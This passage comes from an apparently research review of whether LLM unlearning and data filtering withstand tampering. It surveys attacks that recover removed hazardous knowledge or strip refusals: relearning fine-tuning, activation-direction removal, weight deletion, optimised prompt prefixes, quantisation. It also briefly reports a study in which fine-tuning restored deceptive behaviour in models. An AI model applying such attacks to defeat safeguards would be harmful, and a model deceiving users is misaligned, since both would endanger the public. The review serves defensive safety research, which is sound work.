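Here δ is the change and ρ limits its size. At each step, SAM estimates which δ would undo the most forgetting, calculates the gradient at θ + δ, and uses that gradient to update θ. This is much like TAR with a one-step simulated attack.

A flat loss surface should slow relearning because the attacker has to move the weights further. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature k, moving a distance d raises the loss by about ½kd². A move of 0.1 therefore raises the forget loss by 0.5 if k is 100, but by only 0.005 if k is 1, where the attacker must move ten times as far to reach 0.5. However, SAM only encourages flatness within the distance ρ, and an attacker who keeps training can move the weights beyond it. Common optimisers such as Adam also enlarge the steps when gradients are small, so the attacker may not need ten times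 as many steps to go ten times as far.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared NPO with and without SAM in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. They took models that had never learned about 20 of the TOFU authors, applied each defence, and then fine-tuned the models on facts about those authors. They scored each model on how much of the answers it could reproduce. When attacker and defender used the same facts, after five passes through the data the nine-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B scored 48% with SAM, 67% with NPO alone and 91% with no defence. When they used different facts about the same authors, the model scored 93% whether or not NPO was combined with SAM. SAM did not help on WMDP either, where accuracy on biology after 125 steps of relearning was 38.5% with SAM and 36.4% without it. All the defences in these tests had to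 keep at least 95% of the model's general performance.

Lang and colleagues look for a similar effect by changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, while leaving the loss alone. Cruder optimisers, they found, often make unlearning harder to undo. One-bit Adam reduces each part of an update to its sign, so the program knows which way to move each weight but not by how much. Zeroth-order methods don't calculate gradients at all. They nudge the weights at random, compare the losses, and move in whichever direction seems better:

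g ≈ [ℓ(θ + μv) − ℓ(θ − μv)] / (2μ) · v

Here v is a random direction and μ is the size of the nudge. Averaged over many directions, this estimate follows the slope of a smoothed landscape, in which narrow valleys largely disappear. The model is therefore more likely to settle at a point where small changes have little effect.

The team tested the idea against relearning attacks, typically of 100 steps, and against quantisation, which rounds weights to make a model smaller. Rounding can reverse unlearning by accident. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, rounding to the nearest tenth turns both values into 0.3 and the edit is lost. In one test, the researchers used NPO to make models forget Harry Potter books and BBC news articles, then rounded the weights to four bits. Before rounding, all the optimisers they compared gave similar results on both forgetting and retaining knowledge.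 After rounding, more of the forgotten text came back in models trained with standard Adam than with one-bit Adam, and Sophia, the most sophisticated optimiser, did worst. Zeroth-order methods were robust but removed knowledge less precisely, so the team combined them with ordinary gradients.

### Editing the minor directions

In May 2026, Xiao, Xu and colleagues proposed another explanation in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. A model's activations vary a lot along a few directions, which they call dominant components, and only slightly along many others, which they call minor components. They found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of those changes. Relearning reverses much less of any change to the minor components.

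Their simplified mathematical model predicts that the share of a change reversed after T steps of relearning is about

1 − exp(−aσ²T)

where σ² is how much the activations vary along a direction and a is a constant. If aσ² is 0.1 for a dominant direction, 50 steps reverse 99% of the change. If it is 0.001 for a minor one, the same 50 steps reverse 5%. The formula assumes that the attacker's text has the same dominant directions as the forget set, and that the network behaves almost linearly during training.

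Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant directions from activations before calculating the unlearning loss. The researchers combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which, like rerouting, makes new activations orthogonal to the old ones. They also tried it with the earlier technique CIR, which removes dominant components from the weight updates.

To test relearning, researchers unlearned a set of facts, fine-tuned the model on 80% of them, and asked about the other 20%. The two parts shared as little information as possible, so a correct answer probably came from what remained in the weights. The table gives results, in percent, for cybersecurity questions on Llama 3.1 8B.

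| Method | Before relearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

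The best combination held accuracy after relearning to 31.6% while barely lowering the MMLU score. MCU alone did little. It lowered accuracy after relearning by less than a point for RMU and about four points for MLP Breaking, and both models lost some general ability. With MLP Breaking, most of the improvement came from CIR. MCU alone should have helped much more if minor components were the whole explanation.

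### Sealing the gradients

Li and colleagues' own defence, published in September 2026, tries to weaken the signal that an attacker's fine-tuning learns from. Each layer contains thousands of small units called gates. Each gate calculates a number u from its input and passes it through a fixed curve, which in these models is SiLU, φ(u) = u/(1 + e^(−u)). The gradient that fine-tuning uses to adjust a gate's weights is proportional to the slope of this curve at u. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0 but only about −0.03 at u = −5, so fine-tuning changes a gate with a strongly negative u very little.

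Gradient sealing first fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden subject and records which gates rise most. It then returns to the original weights and trains the model to push u below a negative threshold τ in those gates, using the penalty

L_seal = E[max(0, u − τ)²]

This penalty disappears once u is below τ. Two other loss terms suppress forbidden answers and preserve normal behaviour.

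In practice, the seal was partial. On one model, it reduced the average size of the slope in the selected gates by about 24% on forbidden text and 11% on text the developers wanted to keep, leaving it far from zero. Sealed models could still learn harmless material. After fine-tuning on economics, three of them did about as well as unprotected models.

Li and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning all their weights. In the test on invented authors, the defence usually beat the alternatives, but it failed on the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, when the attacker used different facts from the defender. After five passes of fine-tuning, that model scored 92.9% with the defence and 90.9% without it. On Zephyr-7B, WMDP biology accuracy after 125 steps of relearning was 34.1% with the defence and 65.4% without it, while cybersecurity accuracy was 30.2% with it and 43.8% without it.

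In both results, gradient sealing did less than a point better than an older method in the same test. RMU held biology to 34.8%, and NPO held cybersecurity to 31.1%. RMU had done far worse under other teams' attacks, reaching 57.7% on biology in the tests of TAR and 49.8% in those of MCU. The models and data differed, but an attack that barely affects RMU is probably too weak to show whether gradient sealing would withstand a stronger one.

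## Does removed knowledge come back in language models?

In most tests, knowledge removed from a language model comes back after a small amount of fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning text doesn't contain it. But a model fine-tuned on the removed facts may be learning them again, so recovery alone does not prove that the weights still held them. The most informative studies therefore limit the information the attacker gives the model.

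### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949 instead, and a developer trained a model on that fact and then unlearned it. If unlearning truly removes the date, nobody could tell from the final weights which year the model had originally learned. In symbols,

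I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the right answer, θ the trained weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real network, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with the relearning test that Xiao and colleagues later used on MCU. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on four fifths of the forgotten facts and tests it on the rest. Learning the first group doesn't help the model guess the others. The attack can work because unlearning tends to hide all the facts in the same way, so training that exposes some also exposes the rest.

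The attacker trained on 628 facts and tested on 157. Deeb and Roger used this design on Llama 3 8B with four sets of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, WMDP questions with overlaps removed, and the birth years of invented people. To unlearn the facts, they tried RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. They looked mainly at models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on other material.

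The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after the attack, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. For the three sets of facts that the model had learned during its original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method. This overstates the recovery a little, because guessing alone scores 25%. If the original model scores 65%, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores 57%, about four fifths of the way from guessing to the original model's score.

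Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened the unlearning method RMU until accuracy on the retained material dropped to 25%, the attack still recovered most of the years of historical events.

The results were different for the invented birth years, which Deeb and Roger had to teach the model by fine-tuning before unlearning them. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods, which could be close to complete removal. A control that had never learned the birth years scored at most 31.2% after the same attack, so a recovery rate of 35% is barely better than the control if the original model knew nearly all of them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which also teach invented facts by fine-tuning, may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge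 from a model's original training.

A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, recovering some might not recover the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to create a case like this by making a model forget certain birth years while remembering others. The attack raised accuracy on the forgotten years from 35% to 83%, so the test worked there too. It is unclear whether it would work on hidden knowledge that arose more naturally. The test also suits separate facts better than skills. Someone who learns to write one program gets better at writing others, so programming can't be cleanly divided into a part for training and a part for testing.

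### Attacks that add almost no information

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, gave the model even less to learn from. They attacked two copies of Zephyr-7B, one treated with RMU and the other with NPO plus a retain term, and measured recovery with the WMDP biology questions. For comparison, they used Direct Preference Optimization, a common safety training method, to train a third copy to refuse such questions. The original model scored 64.4%. The table gives the accuracy of the three protected models, in percent.

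| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Deleting a few weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Adding an optimised prefix to the prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

The ten examples came from text that deliberately excluded the forgotten material, and training on them lowered MMLU scores by less than two points. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered fully. Ten unrelated texts can't teach a model the answers to more than a thousand specialist questions, so the recovery is strong evidence that the methods had suppressed the knowledge instead of removing it.

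The second attack doesn't train the model at all. Łucki and colleagues compared the average activations of the original and protected models to find the direction in which protection had pushed them. While the model runs, the program removes the part of each activation h that lies along that direction:

h ← h − (h · r)r

Here r is a vector of length 1 pointing in that direction. Suppose a developer unlearns economics, and this moves the activation for "inflation" from (2, 1) to (2, 6). The direction is (0, 1), and removing it leaves (2, 0), which is much closer to the original. For RMU, removing the direction alone restored the full score. The method normally requires the original model for comparison, but the team also developed a version that does not.

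Deleting weights worked for a similar reason. Setting the weights that mattered most to zero raised accuracy by at least ten points in each model, though they made up only 0.9% of the RMU model, 2.0% of the NPO model and 2.4% of the refusal-trained one.

The optimised prefix is an input attack, and its success contradicts an earlier result, in which RMU's developers ran the search program GCG for 2,500 steps without success. Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to RMU, which disrupts the model's activations once the model detects a forbidden subject. They looked for text that would prevent this detection when placed before the question. They optimised the prefix on six questions, and it raised the RMU model's accuracy across the whole test by 24 points. GCG's earlier failure was therefore due more to the limits of that search than to the strength of RMU.

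Multiple-choice scores are better evidence of what the model's weights contain than of how much the model could help an attacker. With some prefixes, the RMU model could hold a conversation again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes that recovered the most accuracy did not always make the model fluent.

NPO resisted every attack in the table better than RMU did, which Łucki and colleagues see as a sign of deeper unlearning. NPO also damaged the model more, lowering MMLU accuracy from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%. This damage probably doesn't explain all of NPO's resistance, because the refusal-trained model scored even lower on MMLU (49.7%), yet every attack recovered more knowledge from it than from the NPO model.

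### Can tampering predict what prompts will do?

Tampering with a model might help developers estimate how much removed knowledge could be recovered by prompts that nobody has thought of yet. Those prompts are a concern even for developers who keep their weights private and may see little reason to worry about fine-tuning. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 65 models in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, saved eight versions of each at different stages, and added a model released by TAR's developers. They tested every model with five input attacks and six kinds of tampering, which included fine-tuning, deleting weights and altering activations.

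The table shows results for the best version of each of five of the methods. The first three columns give percent accuracy on WMDP biology questions, and the last gives the MT-Bench conversation score (out of 10) before any attack.

| Method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
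| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Representation rerouting had the best balance of forgetting and general ability before the attacks, but its accuracy rose by 40 points under tampering. Some of the fine-tuning text covered the forgotten subject, so these results are better evidence of how little fine-tuning an attacker needs to restore the knowledge than of how much knowledge the weights still held.

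TAR was the exception, since only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its accuracy by more than ten points. But the model could barely hold a conversation, so Che and colleagues consider its resistance unremarkable.

A broken model can look robust because it has little ability left to recover. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found three such models based on Llama 3.1 8B. After a relearning attack, their accuracy on the forgotten subject rose by at most 1.2 points. A model can also look less robust than it is. On a different base model, fine-tuning partly repaired the general damage from unlearning, which raised the score without specifically restoring the forgotten knowledge.

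Che and colleagues tested whether the success of tampering could predict the success of prompts. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning also did at least as well as a private input attack from the UK government's AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65. A developer could therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what prompts might recover, though not as a guaranteed upper limit.

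Milder tampering better indicated which models were most vulnerable to prompts. Models that recovered more of the removed knowledge after harmless fine-tuning or the deletion of weights also tended to recover more under input attacks. Adding tampering results to a statistical model that predicted the result of the worst input attack modestly improved the correlation between predicted and actual results, from 0.77 to 0.83.

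These 65 models all derive from one base model, and most are snapshots of the same few training runs, so they are less varied than 65 separately trained models would be. The comparison also depends on the strength of the input attacks. The best one raised RMU's accuracy by only 8 points, a third of the gain Łucki and colleagues achieved with their adapted prefix on a different RMU model. In their tests, however, fine-tuning recovered more than the prefix did.

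Simple prompts can still extract removed knowledge from some unlearned models. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), adversarial prompts such as role-play and rephrased questions extracted the target information from an unprotected model 87.5% of the time. For four unlearning methods based on fine-tuning, the rate was only 3.2 to 14.7 percentage points lower, even though the methods had appeared to work on ordinary questions.

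*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that even successful unlearning may not be enough if a model is good at using information in its prompt, because a user can put the removed material there. A test of whether knowledge remains in the weights therefore has to exclude prompts that supply it.

### Rounding the weights

Quantisation can restore forgotten text without any training or special prompt. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one behind NPO) tested this on models that had unlearned either the Harry Potter novels or BBC news articles. Across the methods that included a retain term, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83% after rounding to four bits.

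Rounding to N bits replaces each weight with the nearest multiple of a step size:

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where max|w| is the largest weight in the group, ignoring its sign. If the largest weight is 0.8, the step is 0.1 at four bits and 0.00625 at eight. A change from 0.31 to 0.33 therefore disappears at four bits, where both values become 0.3. At eight bits, they become 0.3125 and 0.33125, so most of the change survives.

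Developers who want to preserve a model's other abilities usually remove knowledge with small weight updates, and rounding the weights to four bits erases many of these changes. The rounded model is then close to a rounded copy of the original, which still has most of the knowledge.

The next table shows how closely several models' continuations of passages from the Harry Potter novels matched the actual text. A score of 100 would be a perfect match. Both unlearning methods in the table used a retain term that kept the model's predictions on other text close to the original model's.

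| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Control trained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

The unlearned models were about as bad at continuing the novels as the control at full precision, but almost as good as the original when quantised to four bits. Rounding the weights adds no information about Harry Potter, and it did not help the control, so the text must still have been in the unlearned models' weights. This result is some of the clearest evidence of suppression, even though most people who quantise a model aren't trying to attack it.

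The effect varied with the retain term. When gradient ascent used ordinary training on the retain set instead, the score at four bits was only 17.9. Two more sophisticated ways of rounding to four bits, which use sample text to choose the rounded values, gave nearly the same results on the news articles as simple rounding.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a defence that makes larger updates, but only to the parts of the network most closely connected to the forgotten text. With the version of gradient ascent in the table, this reduced the four-bit score from 75.6 to 16.4. But the side effects could be severe, and on the version with ordinary training on the retain set, it lowered a score for factual answers from 6.7 to zero.

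### How much fine-tuning can a defence withstand?

Most unlearning methods fail within dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning, according to Casper and colleagues, who reviewed the research on open-weight models. Methods designed to resist tampering last longer. Their developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, and TAR's developers ran some attacks for 5,000 steps. But the best defences withstand at most around several hundred steps when other teams test them, according to Casper and colleagues.

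Examples and steps are different units, which can make the gap look larger than it is. Each step usually processes a batch of examples, so at 32 per batch, 10,000 examples take about 310 steps. A defence that withstands 10,000 examples may therefore have lasted no longer than one that withstands several hundred steps.

Even a count of relearning steps is an unreliable measure of robustness if the attacker chose poor settings. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared relearning on forgotten text, retained text and a mixture of the two, and the mixture recovered the most from every unlearning method. Some models seemed robust when the attacker had only retained text, but most of the forgotten content came back once the attacker also had forgotten text. Very small updates recovered nothing, and very large ones destroyed the model. With enough passes through the data, the knowledge came back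 under every unlearning method.

A defence can also fail suddenly. On a related problem, *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) trained models to stop deceiving users and hardened them against attempts to restore the behaviour. After fine-tuning on ten examples of deception, the hardened version of one model, QwQ, was deceptive in about 4% of tests, so an evaluation that stopped there would have suggested that the hardening worked. After 25 examples, it was deceptive in about 84%.

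An unlearning method that scores well before an attack may not resist one. *BLADE* (2026) tested a new method of the same name on invented authors from TOFU. It scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability, while the runner-up, PDU, scored 0.83. A single pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten facts was enough to hurt both methods.

### Tampering with refusals

The broadest comparison of tampering attacks so far, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, KDD 2026), covers refusals more than lost knowledge. It tested 21 open-weight language models against nine attacks. Two attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless data, six fine-tuned it on harmful data, and one altered its internal representations while it ran. An automatic search tried 40 settings for each model and attack pair, about 7,500 trials in all.

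The search looked for the settings that made a model help most with harmful requests, but rejected any that lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a general test, by more than 10% of the original score. Without this limit, an attack can produce a model that complies with every request but can no longer do much. In one such case, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%.

An automatic grader scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. More limited tests suggested that larger models were no safer. Fine-tuning on harmful data raised the score to 0.86 for a model with 32 billion parameters and 0.93 for one with 70 billion.

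The 21 models included five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. TAR again did best, lowering the worst score by 0.12, but it again greatly reduced accuracy on the general test, to about 18% compared with 45% for the undefended model. An earlier version of the study, from February 2026, called Triplet a leading defence. The KDD version concludes that current defences largely fail.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves and tuned two of them to resist a weak attack that used at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. After tuning, one of the two, Booster, reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version, neither defence kept the score below 0.82 on any model.

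These results show how easily an attacker can make a model stop refusing. They are weaker evidence about unlearning, because a model can comply with a request but give a confident, detailed answer that is wrong. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study defences that try to keep knowledge out of a model.

A model that resists fine-tuning may still be vulnerable to other changes. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that attacks on prompts and internal representations, which require fewer resources than fine-tuning, defeated safeguards intended to withstand it.

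### Signs of real resistance

Some results from 2026 are more encouraging. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) confirmed that ordinary NPO is fragile, as three passes of relearning raised accuracy on WMDP biology questions from 26% to 51%. The paper reports that its method, which prepares the model for such an attack, prevents this recovery. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) presents an addition to existing unlearning methods that reduced recovery after harmful and harmless fine-tuning. The protected models were also better at learning an unrelated task, so the addition did not work simply by making them harder to train. The addition slightly lowered their general ability.

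*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) made the more demanding comparison, with a control model that had never learned the forgotten data. Its method changes how whole matrices of weights are updated during unlearning. The researchers had models forget a tenth of a dataset, then fine-tuned them on a random tenth of the forgotten part. They measured how much of an answer a model needed to see before it could complete the rest. With NPO and the new updates, the unlearned model stayed close to the control throughout the attack. But the attack used only a small share of the forgotten data, so the result does not show how the model would respond to a larger attack.

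The strongest evidence of resistance comes from Xiao and colleagues, who used Deeb and Roger's test on knowledge from the model's original training. The combination that worked best on cybersecurity, MLP Breaking and CIR with their own MCU, did even better on biology. Llama 3.1 8B answered 64.0% of the biology questions correctly before unlearning and 22.8% after, and relearning raised this only to 26.4%, about chance. On the years of historical events, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 25.9% and recovered to 30.9%. MMLU accuracy dropped by less than 1.5 percentage points in both cases.

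The same attack raised biology accuracy to 58.8% when the researchers used MLP Breaking alone, so a weak attack does not explain this result. The result did depend on how many dominant directions MCU removed. The researchers had it remove eight for biology, and with only two, accuracy after relearning was 36.7%. They leave quantisation and adversarial prompts to future work, so it is unknown whether the knowledge would stay hidden if someone rounded the weights to four bits.

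## Is a concept that was never learned harder to restore?

Expert knowledge that a language model never learned is usually harder to restore than knowledge that a developer tried to remove, but restoring it can still take little effort. In image models, leaving a concept out of training offers less protection, because a trained model can learn a new object or face from a few pictures. The usual way to keep a concept out is data filtering, which removes text or images about it before training.

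### Filtering biology out of a language model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They first removed text on topics related to biological weapons from the training data of some models.

Their filter has two stages. A program first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from specialist papers. About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to raise concern and go straight into the training data. A small classifier then checks the rest and rejects those that look hazardous. Because the simple word search clears most documents, the full pipeline took only 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² used to train the model.

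The team tried two versions of the filter. The strong filter rejected every document that the word search flagged, without using the classifier. It removed 8.4% of documents from the main training data and 9.4% from a final phase of higher-quality text. The weak filter did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5.0% of documents. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens.

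O'Brien and colleagues used the WMDP biology questions to measure what the models knew, but they found that a model could score 46% just by choosing the longest answer. They dropped the 405 questions that three other language models all answered correctly without seeing the question itself, which left 868. In a second test, they had the model rate each answer separately so that it could not compare the options. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score about 25% on the two biology tests.

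| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |

The filtered models did no better than chance when they rated each answer separately, but they scored about ten points above chance on multiple choice. Perhaps they had still learned some of the material, or had learned general tricks for such questions.

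The researchers then fine-tuned the models on hazardous topics for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best methods applied after training. They mainly compared filtering with representation rerouting, and left out TAR because it required a lot of compute and had damaged models in other teams' tests. Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid rerouting but did not raise the filtered models' biology scores. One would expect this if rerouting had hidden the knowledge and filtering had kept the models from learning it.

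O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computation, and note that the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) write in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computation would cost less than $100 if an attacker already has suitable text.

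An attacker may not need to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested the models with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well with the passage, so a search tool could supply what filtering had left out. Adding representation rerouting made the models much worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. The researchers point out that a person who can find the passage could also read it themselves, which limits how much the model helps.

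They also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the models false biology. This slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions, but on other tests it often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models more familiar with the subject and so better at guessing.

### Where filtering did little

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, its open-weight models from 2025. It reused the filters for hazardous content from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. To measure the effect, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in the same way. They trained both to stop refusing requests, so that refusals would not hide the models'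 knowledge. The two then performed similarly on biology.

A filter that removes half of the documents on a subject still leaves most of the facts in the training data, because textbooks, papers and websites repeat the main ones many times. O'Brien and colleagues instead accepted many false alarms in order to miss as little as possible, and their word search caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set. Their experiment is also better evidence about filtering in general, because their models differed only in the training data, while gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in other ways too. Casper and colleagues conclude that the success of filtering may depend on the details of how it is done, which developers seldom publish.

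Filtering also seems to work poorly against tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models trained by another team, one of them on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the other, and it was much easier to manipulate with prompts that contained examples of the unwanted behaviour.

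Their explanation is that facts and attitudes come from different parts of the data. A precise scientific fact may appear in only a few documents, and a model that was not trained on them is unlikely to infer the fact. Rudeness requires no special information, so a model that has learned ordinary language already has the words for it and can learn the style from a few examples.

The distinction between facts and attitudes does not cover every case, however. Casper and colleagues say that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering and has failed to durably suppress narrow scientific topics. Removing a narrow topic leaves closely related material in the data, which may teach the model much of what was removed. They add that nobody yet has a good theory of which abilities a model will gain from a given set of documents, so a developer cannot tell from the filtered data alone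 what the model will be able to do.

### Learning something for the first time can be cheap

Even if filtering keeps a model from learning a concept, restoring the concept is only as hard as teaching it to the finished model. That can take far less effort than the original training, because the model already knows much that helps it learn the concept.

Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data for protein language models, which learn patterns in the amino acid sequences of proteins. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Filtering made them worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins grew with model size, mainly because the unfiltered models improved faster.

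Fine-tuning on the missing viral proteins restored the lost performance. Larger models cost more to fine-tune, but the largest needed only $47 to $79 of computing time. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning it took less than 0.5% of the computation used to train it originally. These models meet the strictest definition of removal because they had never learned the viral sequences, but they had learned how proteins work in general.

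### Filtering children out of image models

Developers have considered filtering training data to stop image models from producing child sexual abuse material. Removing only illegal images is not enough, because models can combine concepts they learned separately. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend removing images of children from datasets that include adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

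*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested how much protection comes from filtering a concept out of the training data. The researchers used a harmless proxy, children wearing glasses, and trained image models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets. People judged whether the generated pictures showed the proxy.

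The filters were imperfect. The team compared more than 20 automatic ways to detect children in images, and the best found about 94% of them. In a dataset of billions of images, it would miss millions. On one dataset, the same method wrongly flagged 35% of the images without children.

Koltermann (2026) reports in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* that filtering made the proxy harder to produce, but added only up to about ten attempts. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters offer limited protection when a company keeps the weights private and none when it releases them. They caution that real abuse material is more complex than their proxy, and that the law prevents them from checking how well the result carries over.

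A perfect filter would not solve the problem for open models either. Creţu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character, but after fine-tuning the model drew it reliably. A model that never learned a visual concept can therefore resist prompts well but have almost no protection against someone who can change its weights. O'Brien and colleagues found much stronger protection for biology, probably because a few pictures show most of what there is to know about a character's appearance, while a scientific field consists of thousands of separate facts.

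Filtering also changed pictures that had nothing to do with abuse. When asked for a mother, the unfiltered models often drew a woman with a baby. The filtered models left out the baby and drew a noticeably older woman. On one dataset, they also had more trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because most playground pictures had children in them. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems but caused others. A standard measure of image quality detected almost none of the changes.

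### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

Lee and colleagues developed a method that takes less compute than retraining on filtered data. It uses distillation, in which one model learns to copy another's outputs. Their Korean experiment had shown that this works when a new model copies one that never learned the language. They then tested whether it would still work if the copied model had learned Korean and then unlearned it.

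The unlearned models recovered the skill quickly when fine-tuned, but new models trained to copy their outputs learned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The unlearned model's weights may still have contained the knowledge, but the new model was trained only on its outputs, which contained little of it. The quality of the original unlearning therefore matters. For arithmetic, copying worked less well after unlearning with RMU, which had left 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for the best method.

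Copying into an entirely new model still takes a lot of computation. UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) saves some of it by damaging the unlearned model instead of starting again:

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

Here N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to replace, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.50 with a noise value of 0.30 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.218. The developer then trains the damaged model to copy the unlearned one until it has regained its general ability. A larger α destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but the model then needs more training to recover.

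At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% as much computation and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. The tests used models of about 100 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 steps, so it is unclear whether UNDO would still match retraining under a longer attack.

The result was weaker on a realistic task. When Lee and colleagues tested UNDO on Gemma 2 2B with the WMDP questions, the model became more resistant to relearning, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88%. Other methods had a similar trade-off between resistance and MMLU score. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little repair training, because they used text equal to only 0.015% of the model's original training data.

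### Confining a topic to weights that can be deleted

Another approach lets the model learn the topic but controls where the topic is stored. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), the developer adds extra neurons to the network, trains it so that text on the unwanted topic changes mainly those neurons, and then deletes them. In a test on a model of 28 million parameters, filtering was more resistant to retraining than routing. After correction for general damage to the model, routing was about as resistant as RMU, and combining the two worked better than either alone.

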